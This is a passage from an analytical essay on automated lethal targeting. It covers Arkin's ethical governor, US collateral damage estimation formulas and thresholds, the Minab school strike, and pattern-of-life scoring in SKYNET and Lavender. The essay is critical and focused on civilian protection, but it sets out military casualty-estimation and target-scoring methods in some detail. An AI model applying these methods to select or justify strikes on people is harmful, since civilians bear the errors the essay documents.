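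Human review had weakened at the same time. The Defense Department's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90% overall, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the site before the launch. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing military tasks.

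In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission judged the strike more harshly. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because the United States had acted recklessly and had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

The Pentagon had still not published its own findings by November 26. It opened an independent investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and interviewed service members involved in the strike. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the results on July 13. By September, officials were saying the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School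 Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect the report's release before November 3. The accounts of what caused the strike therefore come from unnamed officials, and outsiders cannot yet compare them with the evidence.

If those accounts are right, a governor that used the same database would probably have approved the strike. It would have found a listed military target and no record of a school, so the prohibition on attacking schools would not have been triggered. A no-strike list would have helped only if someone had added the school to it. After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. But they could have found the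 2019 remarks only if someone had connected them to the system that held those remarks.

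## Estimating civilian harm: collateral damage rules and the proportionality check

An attack can be unlawful because of the people nearby, even if every record about the target is correct. Arkin's governor handles this problem with its collateral damage estimator. American forces already had a procedure for this, called collateral damage estimation, for predicting civilian harm from a planned strike and deciding who may approve it.

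The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) came out in the same year as Arkin's prototype and replaced rules from 2007. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026) lists a July 2024 version as current. The latest version available to the public in full appears to be from 2015 (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015), so some details below may have changed.

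### From a circle on a map to a number of casualties

Before an attack, targeting staff must answer five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Could the weapon's effects reach anything protected? Would a different weapon or method spare it? If not, how many civilian casualties should they expect? And would that harm be excessive, or does a higher commander have to decide?

An analyst answers the second question by drawing a line around the target at a set distance, the collateral effects radius. This distance covers the reach of the blast or fragments plus an allowance for inaccuracy, which combines two errors:

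total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

If 90% of bombs land within 6 meters of the aim point, and the target's true position is within 8 meters of the recorded one 90% of the time, the total error is 10 meters.

The analyst begins with a radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. If nothing protected is inside it, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst goes to the next level, which usually has a smaller radius but puts more restrictions on the attack.

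| Level | What the analyst considers | What a "low" result requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target and everything protected nearby | No restrictions |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons in general | A precision-guided weapon |
| 3 | A particular warhead, fuze and delivery method | That weapon with those settings |
| 4 | How nearby buildings would withstand the blast | For bombs, an explosion underground or inside the target |
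| 5 | The number of civilian casualties | An estimate within the limit, sometimes only by day or only by night |

A "low" estimate still allows some risk. At the first three levels, the radius ends where a person standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. If twenty people stood just outside it, an attack rated "low" might seriously wound one or two of them. Level 4 uses damage to buildings instead, because it assumes civilians are indoors. The Joint Chiefs justify this by noting that nobody can accurately predict where passers-by will be.

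At level 5, the analyst estimates casualties for each building or outdoor area within the radius:

casualties = (affected area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building is in the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if the building is only in the outer half. With guided bombs, the factor for people outdoors is 1.

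The number of people comes from a table that lists more than two dozen types of place, including apartment blocks, schools, restaurants and warehouses. It has separate columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The public version is blank because each regional command uses its own figures. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research center, helps produce them.

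Suppose an apartment block measures 100 by 50 feet and has four floors, or 20,000 square feet in all. Half of it is within the outer part of the radius. With invented densities of 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 6 at night, the estimates are:

- Day: 10 × 2 × 0.25 = 5 casualties
- Night: 10 × 6 × 0.25 = 15 casualties

If the limit is 10, the analyst can mark the target "day attack only". If the building were a few meters closer, with one corner in the inner half of the radius, the factor would rise to 1 and the estimates would quadruple to 20 and 60.

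The limit is the noncombatant casualty cut-off value, a number in the rules of engagement. Under the 2015 instruction, if every estimate exceeded it, the secretary of defense or the president made the decision unless they had delegated it. The Pentagon removed these cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, according to the trade publication Defense Daily.

### No-strike lists and unknown buildings

A no-strike list identifies places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, mosques, refugee camps and dams. Regional commands maintain these lists, and staff must check each target against the latest version before an attack. Analysts also use the list to find protected places within the radius, then search recent images for any it omits.

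American rules put cemeteries in the most sensitive category, which supports the choice Arkin's team made in the cemetery scenario. The rules also direct analysts to find out when people visit a cemetery near a target, and to document their observations if they estimate that nobody will be hurt. An analyst could therefore account for a funeral as a gathering of people, which Arkin's rule on landmarks cannot do.

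The procedure also handles some missing information more cautiously than Arkin's interpreter does. Analysts must count every building, however small, unless it is clearly uninhabitable. If they don't know who uses a tent, they assign it the population density of a house in a poor village. A medical tent missing from the map would therefore still add people to the estimate.

But the lists can lose information. If troops have turned a school into a lawful target and it shows no sign of becoming a school again within 12 months, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend removing the protected entry and leaving only the military one, although children might return after that. They also recommend that intelligence staff keep the site under review.

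Images used for an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. That limit does not apply to the database entries, such as the outdated one behind the Minab strike.

### What the procedure leaves out

The Joint Chiefs list several things that the estimate does not cover:

- people and vehicles whose presence nobody can predict, such as passing cars and pedestrians
- secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off stored ammunition
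- weapons that malfunction, and delivery errors that nobody knows about in advance

The American procedure does not require a formal estimate of collateral damage for tank guns, machine guns and aircraft guns of up to 105 millimeters, because the danger comes mainly from where the rounds land. An armed drone with a small cannon could therefore follow the procedure without anyone estimating casualties for its attacks, even though the law on proportionality still applies.

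When time is short, a forward observer or an aircrew may make a quick estimate and report it by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the procedure that can increase risk. Autonomous weapons would probably attack many targets that appear suddenly, and a full analysis by trained staff would often be too slow for these targets.

According to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. An estimator cannot catch this error, because it assumes the target has been identified correctly.

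The Joint Chiefs warn commanders that collateral damage estimates are not "ground truth" or an exact science. A commander is supposed to weigh the estimate along with several other considerations before deciding. In Arkin's governor, software makes that decision, and the estimate is the last test it applies.

### How the governor searches for an acceptable attack

Arkin's estimator starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries every release position from which that weapon would work and rejects any that would violate a prohibition, for example because the blast would damage a hospital. For each remaining position, it adds up the expected damage to buildings and people, then keeps the position with the least. If that damage is more than is allowed for a target of that importance, the estimator switches to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon passes,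 the governor blocks the attack.

The estimator needs to know how far each weapon's effects extend. The prototype used these figures against a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to fighters | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
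| GBU-12 bomb (500 lb) | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

Arkin's team made up all of these figures to demonstrate the search, so the figures are not evidence of how the real weapons perform.

The limits on harm are hypothetical too. Someone rates the military necessity of attacking a target from 1 to 5, and a table gives the most collateral damage the governor allows for that rating.

| Military necessity | Most damage allowed |
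|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The table does not define how many deaths separate "low" from "medium", so someone would have to choose those numbers before the governor could use it. For level 5 targets, the table allows even the highest category of damage, so the governor would never reject an attack on one as disproportionate unless that category has an upper limit.

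### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

In the team's second test scenario, the simulated aircraft from the cemetery test finds an enemy convoy in the other kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition blocks the attack at first, even though the hospital is nearby. The hospital rule apparently applies only if the attack would damage the hospital, whereas the cultural-property rule forbids attacking anyone near a landmark.

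An obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the estimator begins with the GBU-12. Under the invented figures, the bomb can land up to 1,000 feet from the convoy and still destroy it, so the estimator has many positions to consider. It rejects those that would damage the hospital. It also rejects those that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify that much harm.

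The estimator finds a position that spares both buildings, and the governor permits the attack, although the strike may kill the people in the taxi. Arkin's team reported this as the correct result under their rules, since no position for the bomb avoided all civilian casualties and the convoy's rating allowed limited harm.

The taxi also shows an advantage of estimating harm at the moment of attack. Planners using the American tables hours earlier could not have predicted that it would be there, but the aircraft's camera can detect it. For the apartment building, however, a table may give a better estimate than the camera, which cannot see through the roof.

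A less destructive attack might also have been possible. The estimator stops at the first weapon that passes, so it never tries the Hellfire, whose civilian radius in the table is only 20 feet. Had someone rated the convoy 1 instead of 2, the governor would have rejected the bomb and gone on to the missile, which would probably have spared the taxi. A Hellfire has only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy under the invented figures, but the aircraft carries four. If each has an independent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

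1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

A commander might still prefer the bomb for its 90% chance of success. But the law requires attackers to take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, and this search allows the taxi deaths without calculating how many of them a less certain attack would prevent. Engineers could fix this by having the estimator compare all the weapons before choosing one.

### How population data decide the result

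The estimator counted the taxi because the scenario supplied it. In a real town, the bomb's 2,000-foot radius for civilian harm, about 610 meters, would cover a large area:

π × (0.61 km)² ≈ 1.17 km²

The table shows how many people would be inside each circle at two population densities.

| Weapon | Civilian radius | People at 500 per km² | People at 5,000 per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellfire | 20 ft | 0.06 | 0.6 |
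| GBU-12 | 2,000 ft | 580 | 5,800 |

Not everyone inside the circle would die, but a tenfold error in the population density produces a tenfold error in any estimate based on it. If displaced families had moved into a district since the last census, the governor could count thousands of people as a few hundred and permit an attack it should have blocked, even if its geometry was exact.

The estimator also needs a rule for people indoors. With the invented figures, an apartment building 1,000 feet from the impact would be outside the circle for building damage but inside the one for civilian harm. In the published scenario, the building stays intact and the only possible deaths mentioned are in the taxi. The scenario does not explain whether the estimator treats everyone inside an undamaged building as safe. Flying glass could still injure people near the windows.

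### Choosing a weapon and deciding whether to attack

Sharkey calls choosing the least harmful weapon and aiming it well the "easy proportionality problem". The US military already uses software for this. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. In Sharkey's example, munitions are about to strike near a school with 200 children. The software might recommend a different bomb that would kill 50 of them instead of all 200. Someone still has to decide whether the target is worth 50 children's lives. Sharkey argues that this judgment is qualitative and subjective, and that an accountable commander has to make it.

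A supporter of the governor can reply that a commander makes the proportionality judgment in advance. The rating from 1 to 5 and the table of permitted damage set how much loss of civilian life a given military value can justify, and the machine only applies that limit. A commander with a week and a legal adviser may well set a more careful limit than an exhausted officer with thirty seconds.

American forces tried something similar, with cut-offs for expected civilian deaths. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that the cut-offs originated on October 7, 2001, when an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. US Central Command later set cut-offs in advance. With a cut-off of 6, a general who expected a strike to kill 4 civilians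 could go ahead.

The limit was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. Gersten recalled that the limit varied with the target, from 30 for Osama bin Laden to zero for a low-level commander, which is the same idea as Arkin's table.

Commanders did not treat the number as final. Gersten helped run the air campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and 2016 and sometimes asked Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to authorize a limit of 15. By Gersten's account, Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. This suggests that experienced officers found a preset limit too crude for individual cases, but it could equally mean that the request had become a formality and the limit no longer restrained anyone.

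A preset limit can also be treated as permission for any attack that falls below it. If the limit is six, an attack expected to kill four civilians passes whether the target is a rocket launcher about to fire or a single sentry. Rating targets separately reduces this problem, but a target's military value can change within hours, and the governor would apply the old rating until a person updated it.

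The table also applies to each attack separately. Suppose the governor permits 100 attacks, each expected to kill one civilian. About 100 civilians would die without any attack exceeding "low", and the ethical adaptor would not react if the deaths matched the predictions. The legal rule of proportionality also applies to individual attacks, but a commander who sees the total rising can stop the attacks.

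The reply works best when the limit is zero, because a weapon that may attack only when its estimate of civilian harm is zero does not need to weigh lives against military advantage. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objects that a limit of zero goes well beyond what the law requires, prolongs wars and gives the enemy more time to commit atrocities. A military could accept those drawbacks for its autonomous weapons while leaving other attacks to commanders, but the weapons would still have to establish that no civilians were present.

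Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that strong evidence suggests civilians fare better under lower cut-offs. The Pentagon said it dropped the cut-offs in 2018 because they were neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended them because they forced officials to discuss, before a campaign began, how much civilian harm was acceptable. For an autonomous weapon, that discussion would have to happen beforehand, because someone has to enter the numbers in the table.

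### Comparing estimates with what happened

If a well-calibrated estimator predicts five civilian deaths for each of 100 strikes, the actual total should be about 500. Checking an estimator's calibration requires counting the civilians killed, which the United States has rarely done thoroughly.

Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later advised the Dutch peace organization PAX, told Defense Daily that the military never checks predicted deaths against actual deaths. Ground investigations in Afghanistan had stopped in 2015. Garlasco recalled using old census figures in Iraq, so the estimates could include people who had moved or died. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, has seen differences between predictions and outcomes and considers statistics comparing them necessary. A Pentagon spokesman replied that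 isolating the effect of one tool was generally impractical because many factors contribute to civilian deaths.

Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* notes that both the 2010 study and a 2018 follow-up called for testing the estimates against real strikes. Better data could help commanders as well as civilians. Defense Daily also reported that if the estimates were consistently too high, forces could carry out some attacks they now rule out.

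A strike in Mosul on March 17, 2017, shows how large an error can be. An American aircraft dropped a GBU-38 bomb on two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the Pentagon's report, the bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the previous two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved it if he had known.

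At least two errors contributed to this result. Nobody had counted the people in the building, and the American method does not account for secondary explosions. Arkin's estimator would have needed both the number of people and the risk of a secondary explosion. Given only the information the general had, it would probably have calculated a small blast with few civilians nearby. A stricter limit on civilian harm would have helped only if that limit had been close to zero.

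Official records of actual deaths are also incomplete. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the official total for 2025, which leaves out strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, counts an incident only if it more likely than not involved civilian casualties. If ten incidents each had a 40% chance of involving civilian casualties, about four probably did, but the official count would include none of them. Zahn's *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026) finds dozens of victims from that year unaccounted for. An estimator calibrated on the official figures would predict too few deaths.

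The military has cut staff and systems that could have improved these records. The DoW Inspector General (2026) found that parts of the department had ended funding for a platform that managed civilian harm data. The Department of War (2026) reports that its center for protecting civilians had nine people left by the end of fiscal year 2025. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. The assistant may help staff read reports faster, but it can't make up for testimony that nobody collected.

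Better information before an attack would also help. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the civilian protection program that the administration ended in 2025 had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. Garlasco worked with an American university on one possible source of such information, combined data from mobile phones, which could show when people were in an area.

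Israel has reportedly used phone data this way in Gaza. +972 Magazine and The New York Times reported in 2024 that Israeli officers often estimated how many people were in a building by taking its number of residents before the war and reducing it by the share of people who seemed to have left the neighborhood, which they estimated with the help of phone activity there. If half the neighborhood seemed to have left, officers would assume that a house where ten people used to live now held five. The Israeli military responded that its officers assess the expected harm for each target individually.

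An average like this can give the correct total for a neighborhood but the wrong number for every house in it. Suppose ten houses each had ten residents, and five of the families left. The method would assign five people to each house, which gives the correct total of 50. But each occupied house would still contain ten people, so an officer who chose one as a target would underestimate the number inside by half. If displaced relatives had moved in, the error would be larger.

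Power cuts and damaged networks can also reduce phone activity while residents stay, and young children do not carry phones. If a power cut disconnected half the phones in a district that nobody had left, the method would count half the residents as gone. Watching each building before a strike could reveal some of these errors, but it would take more time and more surveillance aircraft.

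## Observing people over time: pattern-of-life analysis

Whether an attack is lawful can depend on facts that no single image shows. Footage of a man in a field at 3 a.m. with a long tool does not show whether he is burying a bomb or opening an irrigation channel. If he has gone there at that hour every fourth night for a month, when it is his turn for water, he is probably a farmer. A man who stands at a gate with a rifle for eight hours until another man replaces him is probably a guard. Learning when a family is usually home takes many days of watching.

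A pattern of life is a record of activity by people, by vehicles or at a place over days or weeks. Analysts use it to judge who or what they are observing. Militaries use these records to identify people as targets, but they can also use them to protect civilians by timing a strike for when they are away or by canceling it.

### From sightings to a score

Pattern-of-life analysis usually draws on video from drones that circle for days, or phone records that show which cell tower each phone connected to and when. Software joins the sightings into tracks and links the tracks to identities, for example by treating the figure who leaves the same house each morning as one person. It then builds a model of normal behavior and scores each person against it.

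*IBAD* (Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi, 2026) gives a civilian example of such a model. It labels each part of a person's day with an activity, such as home, work or school, and finds a few typical days that recur across the population. In an American travel survey it found six, including a nine-to-five workday, a student's day and a day at home. It then describes each person's day as a mixture of these, so a workday with a shopping trip might be 70% workday, 25% leisure and 5% day at home. The system predicts the mixture from the person's history and gives a higher anomaly score the more the real day differs from the prediction. *BeSTAD* (2025) also compares people with their own past, while *CoBAD* (2025) looks for anomalies in what several people do together, which might reveal a meeting of ten men whose separate movements all look ordinary.

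These scores measure how unusual behavior is, and most unusual behavior has nothing to do with war. A teacher whose mother falls ill may start driving across town at midnight. To find fighters, software has to measure how closely a person's behavior resembles that of known fighters, which requires confirmed examples.

Even the simpler task is hard to test. In *NUMOSIM*, Stanford, He and colleagues (2024) call it nearly impossible to label anomalies accurately in large real datasets, partly because the people labeling them disagree about what counts. They instead simulated 200,000 residents of Los Angeles and altered the routines of a few. In *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection*, funded by a US intelligence research agency, Rahman, Gudavalli and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on about 80,000 of these simulated people, 0.47% of whom had anomalies.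 Their best system scored 0.65 on a measure that is roughly the share of flagged people who are truly anomalous, averaged over all thresholds. Guessing would score 0.0047, so the system does much better than chance. But if it flagged 400 people and was right about 65% of them, 140 would be ordinary residents.

The same system scored a perfect 1.00 on simulated people in Tokyo, 46% of whom had anomalies. In both tests it had learned from correctly labeled examples, which an army in a new war would mostly lack. Rahman and colleagues do not claim that such predictions alone are suitable for consequential decisions about individuals.

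### How a score could enter a governor

Arkin's governor recomputes its evidence at each check and stores nothing between checks, so another system would have to keep the weeks of records and supply a score that the governor can treat as a current fact. That system would probably be far from the weapon, because a drone with an hour of flight time cannot observe a monthly routine. The evidence generator would compare the score with a threshold and post an assertion. The table shows four possibilities.

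| Assertion | What the record has to contain | Effect on the firing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaves like a fighter | Movements or calls that resemble those of known fighters | Supports discrimination, so it can help permit an attack |
| Target has broken with routine | A gap between recent and earlier days | None by itself, but a reason to look again |
| Civilians are usually here at this hour | Their hours over many days | Blocks the attack if a prohibition covers it |
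| Building is usually empty at this hour | Repeated absence at this hour | Can satisfy a rule that requires an empty building |

The interpreter treats missing facts as false, so the third assertion protects civilians only if someone has watched the building. A rule that required the fourth assertion before an attack would be safer.

None of these assertions records how long the observation lasted or how the system reached its result. Human organizations lose this information too. According to the NZ Herald, a former senior Israeli military official said that reports to the leadership did not indicate whether intelligence came from analysts or AI, which made findings hard to evaluate.

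### Signature strikes

In a signature strike, a drone crew attacks people because their behavior matches that of militants, without knowing who they are. The United States carried out such strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. People made the decisions in these strikes, and an autonomous weapon would have to automate their reasoning.

Article 36 objects that the categories behind these strikes do not match the legal definition of a person forces may attack, and that the evidence for a match was often thin. The first objection applies to some signatures more than others. Loading rockets onto a launcher is strong evidence of taking part in the fighting, while visiting a house where a militant lives is not. In a 2013 article that Article 36 cites, the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller likewise judged some reported signatures legally adequate and others inadequate. The US government has not published a count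 of signature strikes or an error rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the method failed.

Defenders of pattern-of-life analysis answer doubts about thin evidence by calling for longer observation. That would help with the farmer, and it might have helped in Kabul in 2021, where a drone crew killed an aid worker and nine relatives after tracking him for about eight hours. It helps less with people who never appear, such as captives whose guards keep them indoors. In January 2015, an American drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, although the White House said the decision to strike had rested on hundreds of hours of surveillance.

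### SKYNET and the seven couriers

The most detailed public numbers come from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Its June 2012 presentation *SKYNET* describes a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phones in Pakistan. The Intercept (2015) published it with a companion presentation, also titled *SKYNET*, that lists the clues: repeated trips between certain cities, frequent handset swaps, phones that are often switched off, and phones that mostly receive calls.

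The NSA had the phones of seven confirmed couriers. Its researchers left out each phone in turn, trained a classifier on the other six and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the one left out. They then added phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". They reported the false alarm rate at a setting that missed half the couriers. The last column below applies that rate to the whole population.

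| Training data | False alarm rate | Phones wrongly flagged among 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| Known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Known couriers and phones from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

If 1,000 couriers had used phones in Pakistan, the better classifier would have flagged 500 of them and 4,400 other people, so about one in ten of the people flagged would have been couriers.

Both error rates are unreliable because they rest on few cases. With seven couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points, and 0.008% of 100,000 test phones is only eight phones. The added training data may also have made the result look better than it was, because the researchers kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, which favors a classifier that looks for such patterns. They assumed that all the random phones belonged to innocent people, although a few may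 not have.

One slide shows a high-scoring phone that probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA had listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who interviews militants travels to the same cities and meets the same people as a courier, so the classifier may have correctly detected that Zaidan behaved like a courier without providing any evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda.

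The slides support a more modest use of the scores, which could help analysts decide whom to investigate. They specify a "human in the loop" to evaluate travel reports, and 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance, far more than expected by chance. Benton Institute's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* relays a much darker interpretation and cites a former NSA and CIA director's remark that "we kill people based on metadata". The remark suggests that phone records contributed to strikes, but the slides do not record a strike based on a SKYNET score.

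### Lavender

Reports from Gaza describe a much closer connection between scores and attacks. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) cites six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the Lavender system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool with the same technology, uses positive-unlabeled learning. The software receives examples of suspected militants but no confirmed list of civilians, and searches the rest of the population for people who resemble the examples. This partly solves the shortage of labels, but any mistake in the examples carries over into the results. A source told +972 Magazine that the examples included civil defense workers, which made the system more likely to mark civilians with similar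 patterns of communication.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists, the officers said. This figure is more informative than SKYNET's false alarm rate because it directly measures how often a flag was right. If it held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were marked in error. If the sample was 300, the margin of error would put that number between about 2,400 and 5,000.

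But the check concerned affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, whereas the legal test is whether a person belongs to Hamas's fighting forces or is taking a direct part in hostilities. The 90% figure also applied to a single threshold. A senior officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", which would add people identified with less confidence.

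The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. IDF rules require an analyst to identify each target, an authorized intelligence officer to approve it and a commander to decide on the strike. Being listed in the database is not enough on its own. In a response to The Guardian, the IDF also denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

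Both accounts could be partly true, since written rules and wartime practice can differ, but they conflict on whether the software scored people. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Israel's signals intelligence unit described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. In a Washington Post report relayed by The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with the systems also described scores. A scoring tool therefore quite likely existed, but these descriptions do not confirm how officers used it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

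### Human confirmation under time pressure

The NSA, according to its slides, and the Israeli military both rely on human review to catch a score's mistakes. The value of that review depends heavily on how much time reviewers spend on each person. One officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. At that rate, reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours. At eight hours per person, it would take 296,000 hours, or roughly 148 years for one analyst working full time. An army could spend that long on each of a few dozen commanders, as Israel reportedly did in earlier wars, but the software was meant to produce many more targets.

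A 20-second check of a target's sex would also catch almost none of the errors that matter, since most men in Gaza are civilians. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An autonomous weapon leaves no time for human checks after launch, so people have to confirm a target's status earlier, and that confirmation may be out of date by the time the weapon fires.

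The American Maven program, whose purposes included pattern-of-life analysis, reached Somalia in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm there. This does not establish that Maven caused more harm, because the number of strikes it assisted is classified and the United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. Helicopters attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third, who said they were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he was right, a record of the vehicle's earlier movements would have shown where it came from, but the surveillance aircraft were mostly watching the compound under attack.

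### Choosing when to strike

Information about when people are at home can be used to spare families or to kill them. According to +972 Magazine, a program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked people marked as targets and alerted officers when they entered their houses. Officers said the Israeli army often bombed these houses at night with families inside, because people were easiest to locate at home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other details. The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

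The same records could direct a strike to an hour when the family is out. Suppose a drone has watched a house for n days and found it empty at 10 a.m. every time. A standard estimate of the chance that it will be empty at 10 a.m. tomorrow is:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If a house has been empty at a given hour every day for two weeks, the estimated probability that it will be empty at that hour the next day is about 94%. Reaching 95% takes 18 days of observation, and reaching 99% takes 98. The formula assumes that tomorrow will be like the days before it, so a school holiday could make the estimate wrong. The estimate would also be wrong if a grandmother who never goes out lived there, because the drone would never have counted her. The record is best used to choose an hour when the house is likely to be empty, and someone still has to look at the house then. Phone-based estimates of occupancy can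 add evidence, but they are averages and can be wrong for a particular house.

Much weaker evidence is enough when pattern-of-life analysis is used to protect civilians, so the threshold for "civilians are usually here at this hour" could be low, like the one for hospitals. A 20% chance that children are in the house is a good reason to wait. If the estimate is wrong, the usual result is a delay, although a target may escape.

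### When the record follows the wrong person

All of this assumes that the record describes one person. If two men in similar clothes walk under an awning and come out the other side, the software may swap their tracks. Suppose this happens in 2% of such encounters. After 50 encounters, the chance that no swap has occurred is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

Watching a person for longer helps to establish their routine, but it also gives the software more chances to lose them. Analysts can reduce the resulting errors by checking the track against something more stable, such as the house where the person sleeps, or by combining video with phone data.

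Phone tracking can misidentify people when phones change hands. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. The new user then inherited the old user's score. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which explains real technologies through a fictional strike, warns that video tracking can also misidentify people who follow similar routes to known targets. A second source helps only if it identifies the person independently. Camera footage of a man holding the phone does not establish that he is the man who used it last month.

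### When routines break down

War changes the behavior that the software learned from. On October 13, 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave within 24 hours. People who had slept in the same house for years moved to relatives' homes, schools and tents, and many had to move again. They also lost phones, shared them and switched them off to save power.

Displacement can make civilians look like fighters. Frequent changes of address and phone number could reportedly raise a person's Lavender score. Suppose each habit was ten times as common among fighters as among civilians before the war, and 2% of the population were fighters. If software treats the two habits as independent evidence, it calculates a 67% chance that a person with both is a fighter. Once nearly everyone has moved and changed phones, the habits no longer distinguish fighters from civilians,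 and the correct figure falls to 2%. Software that still used the old ratios would calculate 67% for most of the displaced population.

Displacement also makes people harder to find. Sources told +972 Magazine that the destruction of homes and the flight of almost the entire population had impaired the army's databases and its programs for linking people to houses. A house might hold three displaced families while its recorded owner slept in a tent elsewhere.

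Engineers could retrain the model on recent data, and Azarijoo and colleagues found that the typical days they learned from one population transferred to another. But both populations were living in peacetime, and the model would need weeks to learn a new routine, by which time people may have fled again. A more cautious design would cancel all pattern-of-life assertions for an area after an evacuation order or heavy bombing. In Arkin's logic, this would remove evidence that helps permit attacks, but it would also remove the assertion "civilians are usually here at this hour" and so disable the prohibition that depends on it. The governor would need a separate rule to block attacks there until someone had observed the area again.

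## Simulating outcomes before acting: consequence engines

A pattern-of-life record describes how people have behaved so far, but the harm from an attack depends on where they will be when the weapon lands. Arkin's governor makes predictions only in its damage estimator, which calculates the immediate effects of a weapon. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, gave prediction a much larger role. His robots have a consequence engine, a component that simulates each possible action and rules out the ones with bad outcomes.

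Winfield built these robots to protect people, and none of them was a weapon. But the consequence engine, like a governor, runs alongside a controller that could work without it. The engine compares what would happen under each option, including doing nothing, whereas a governor tests whether listed conditions hold now.

### From simulated outcomes to a choice

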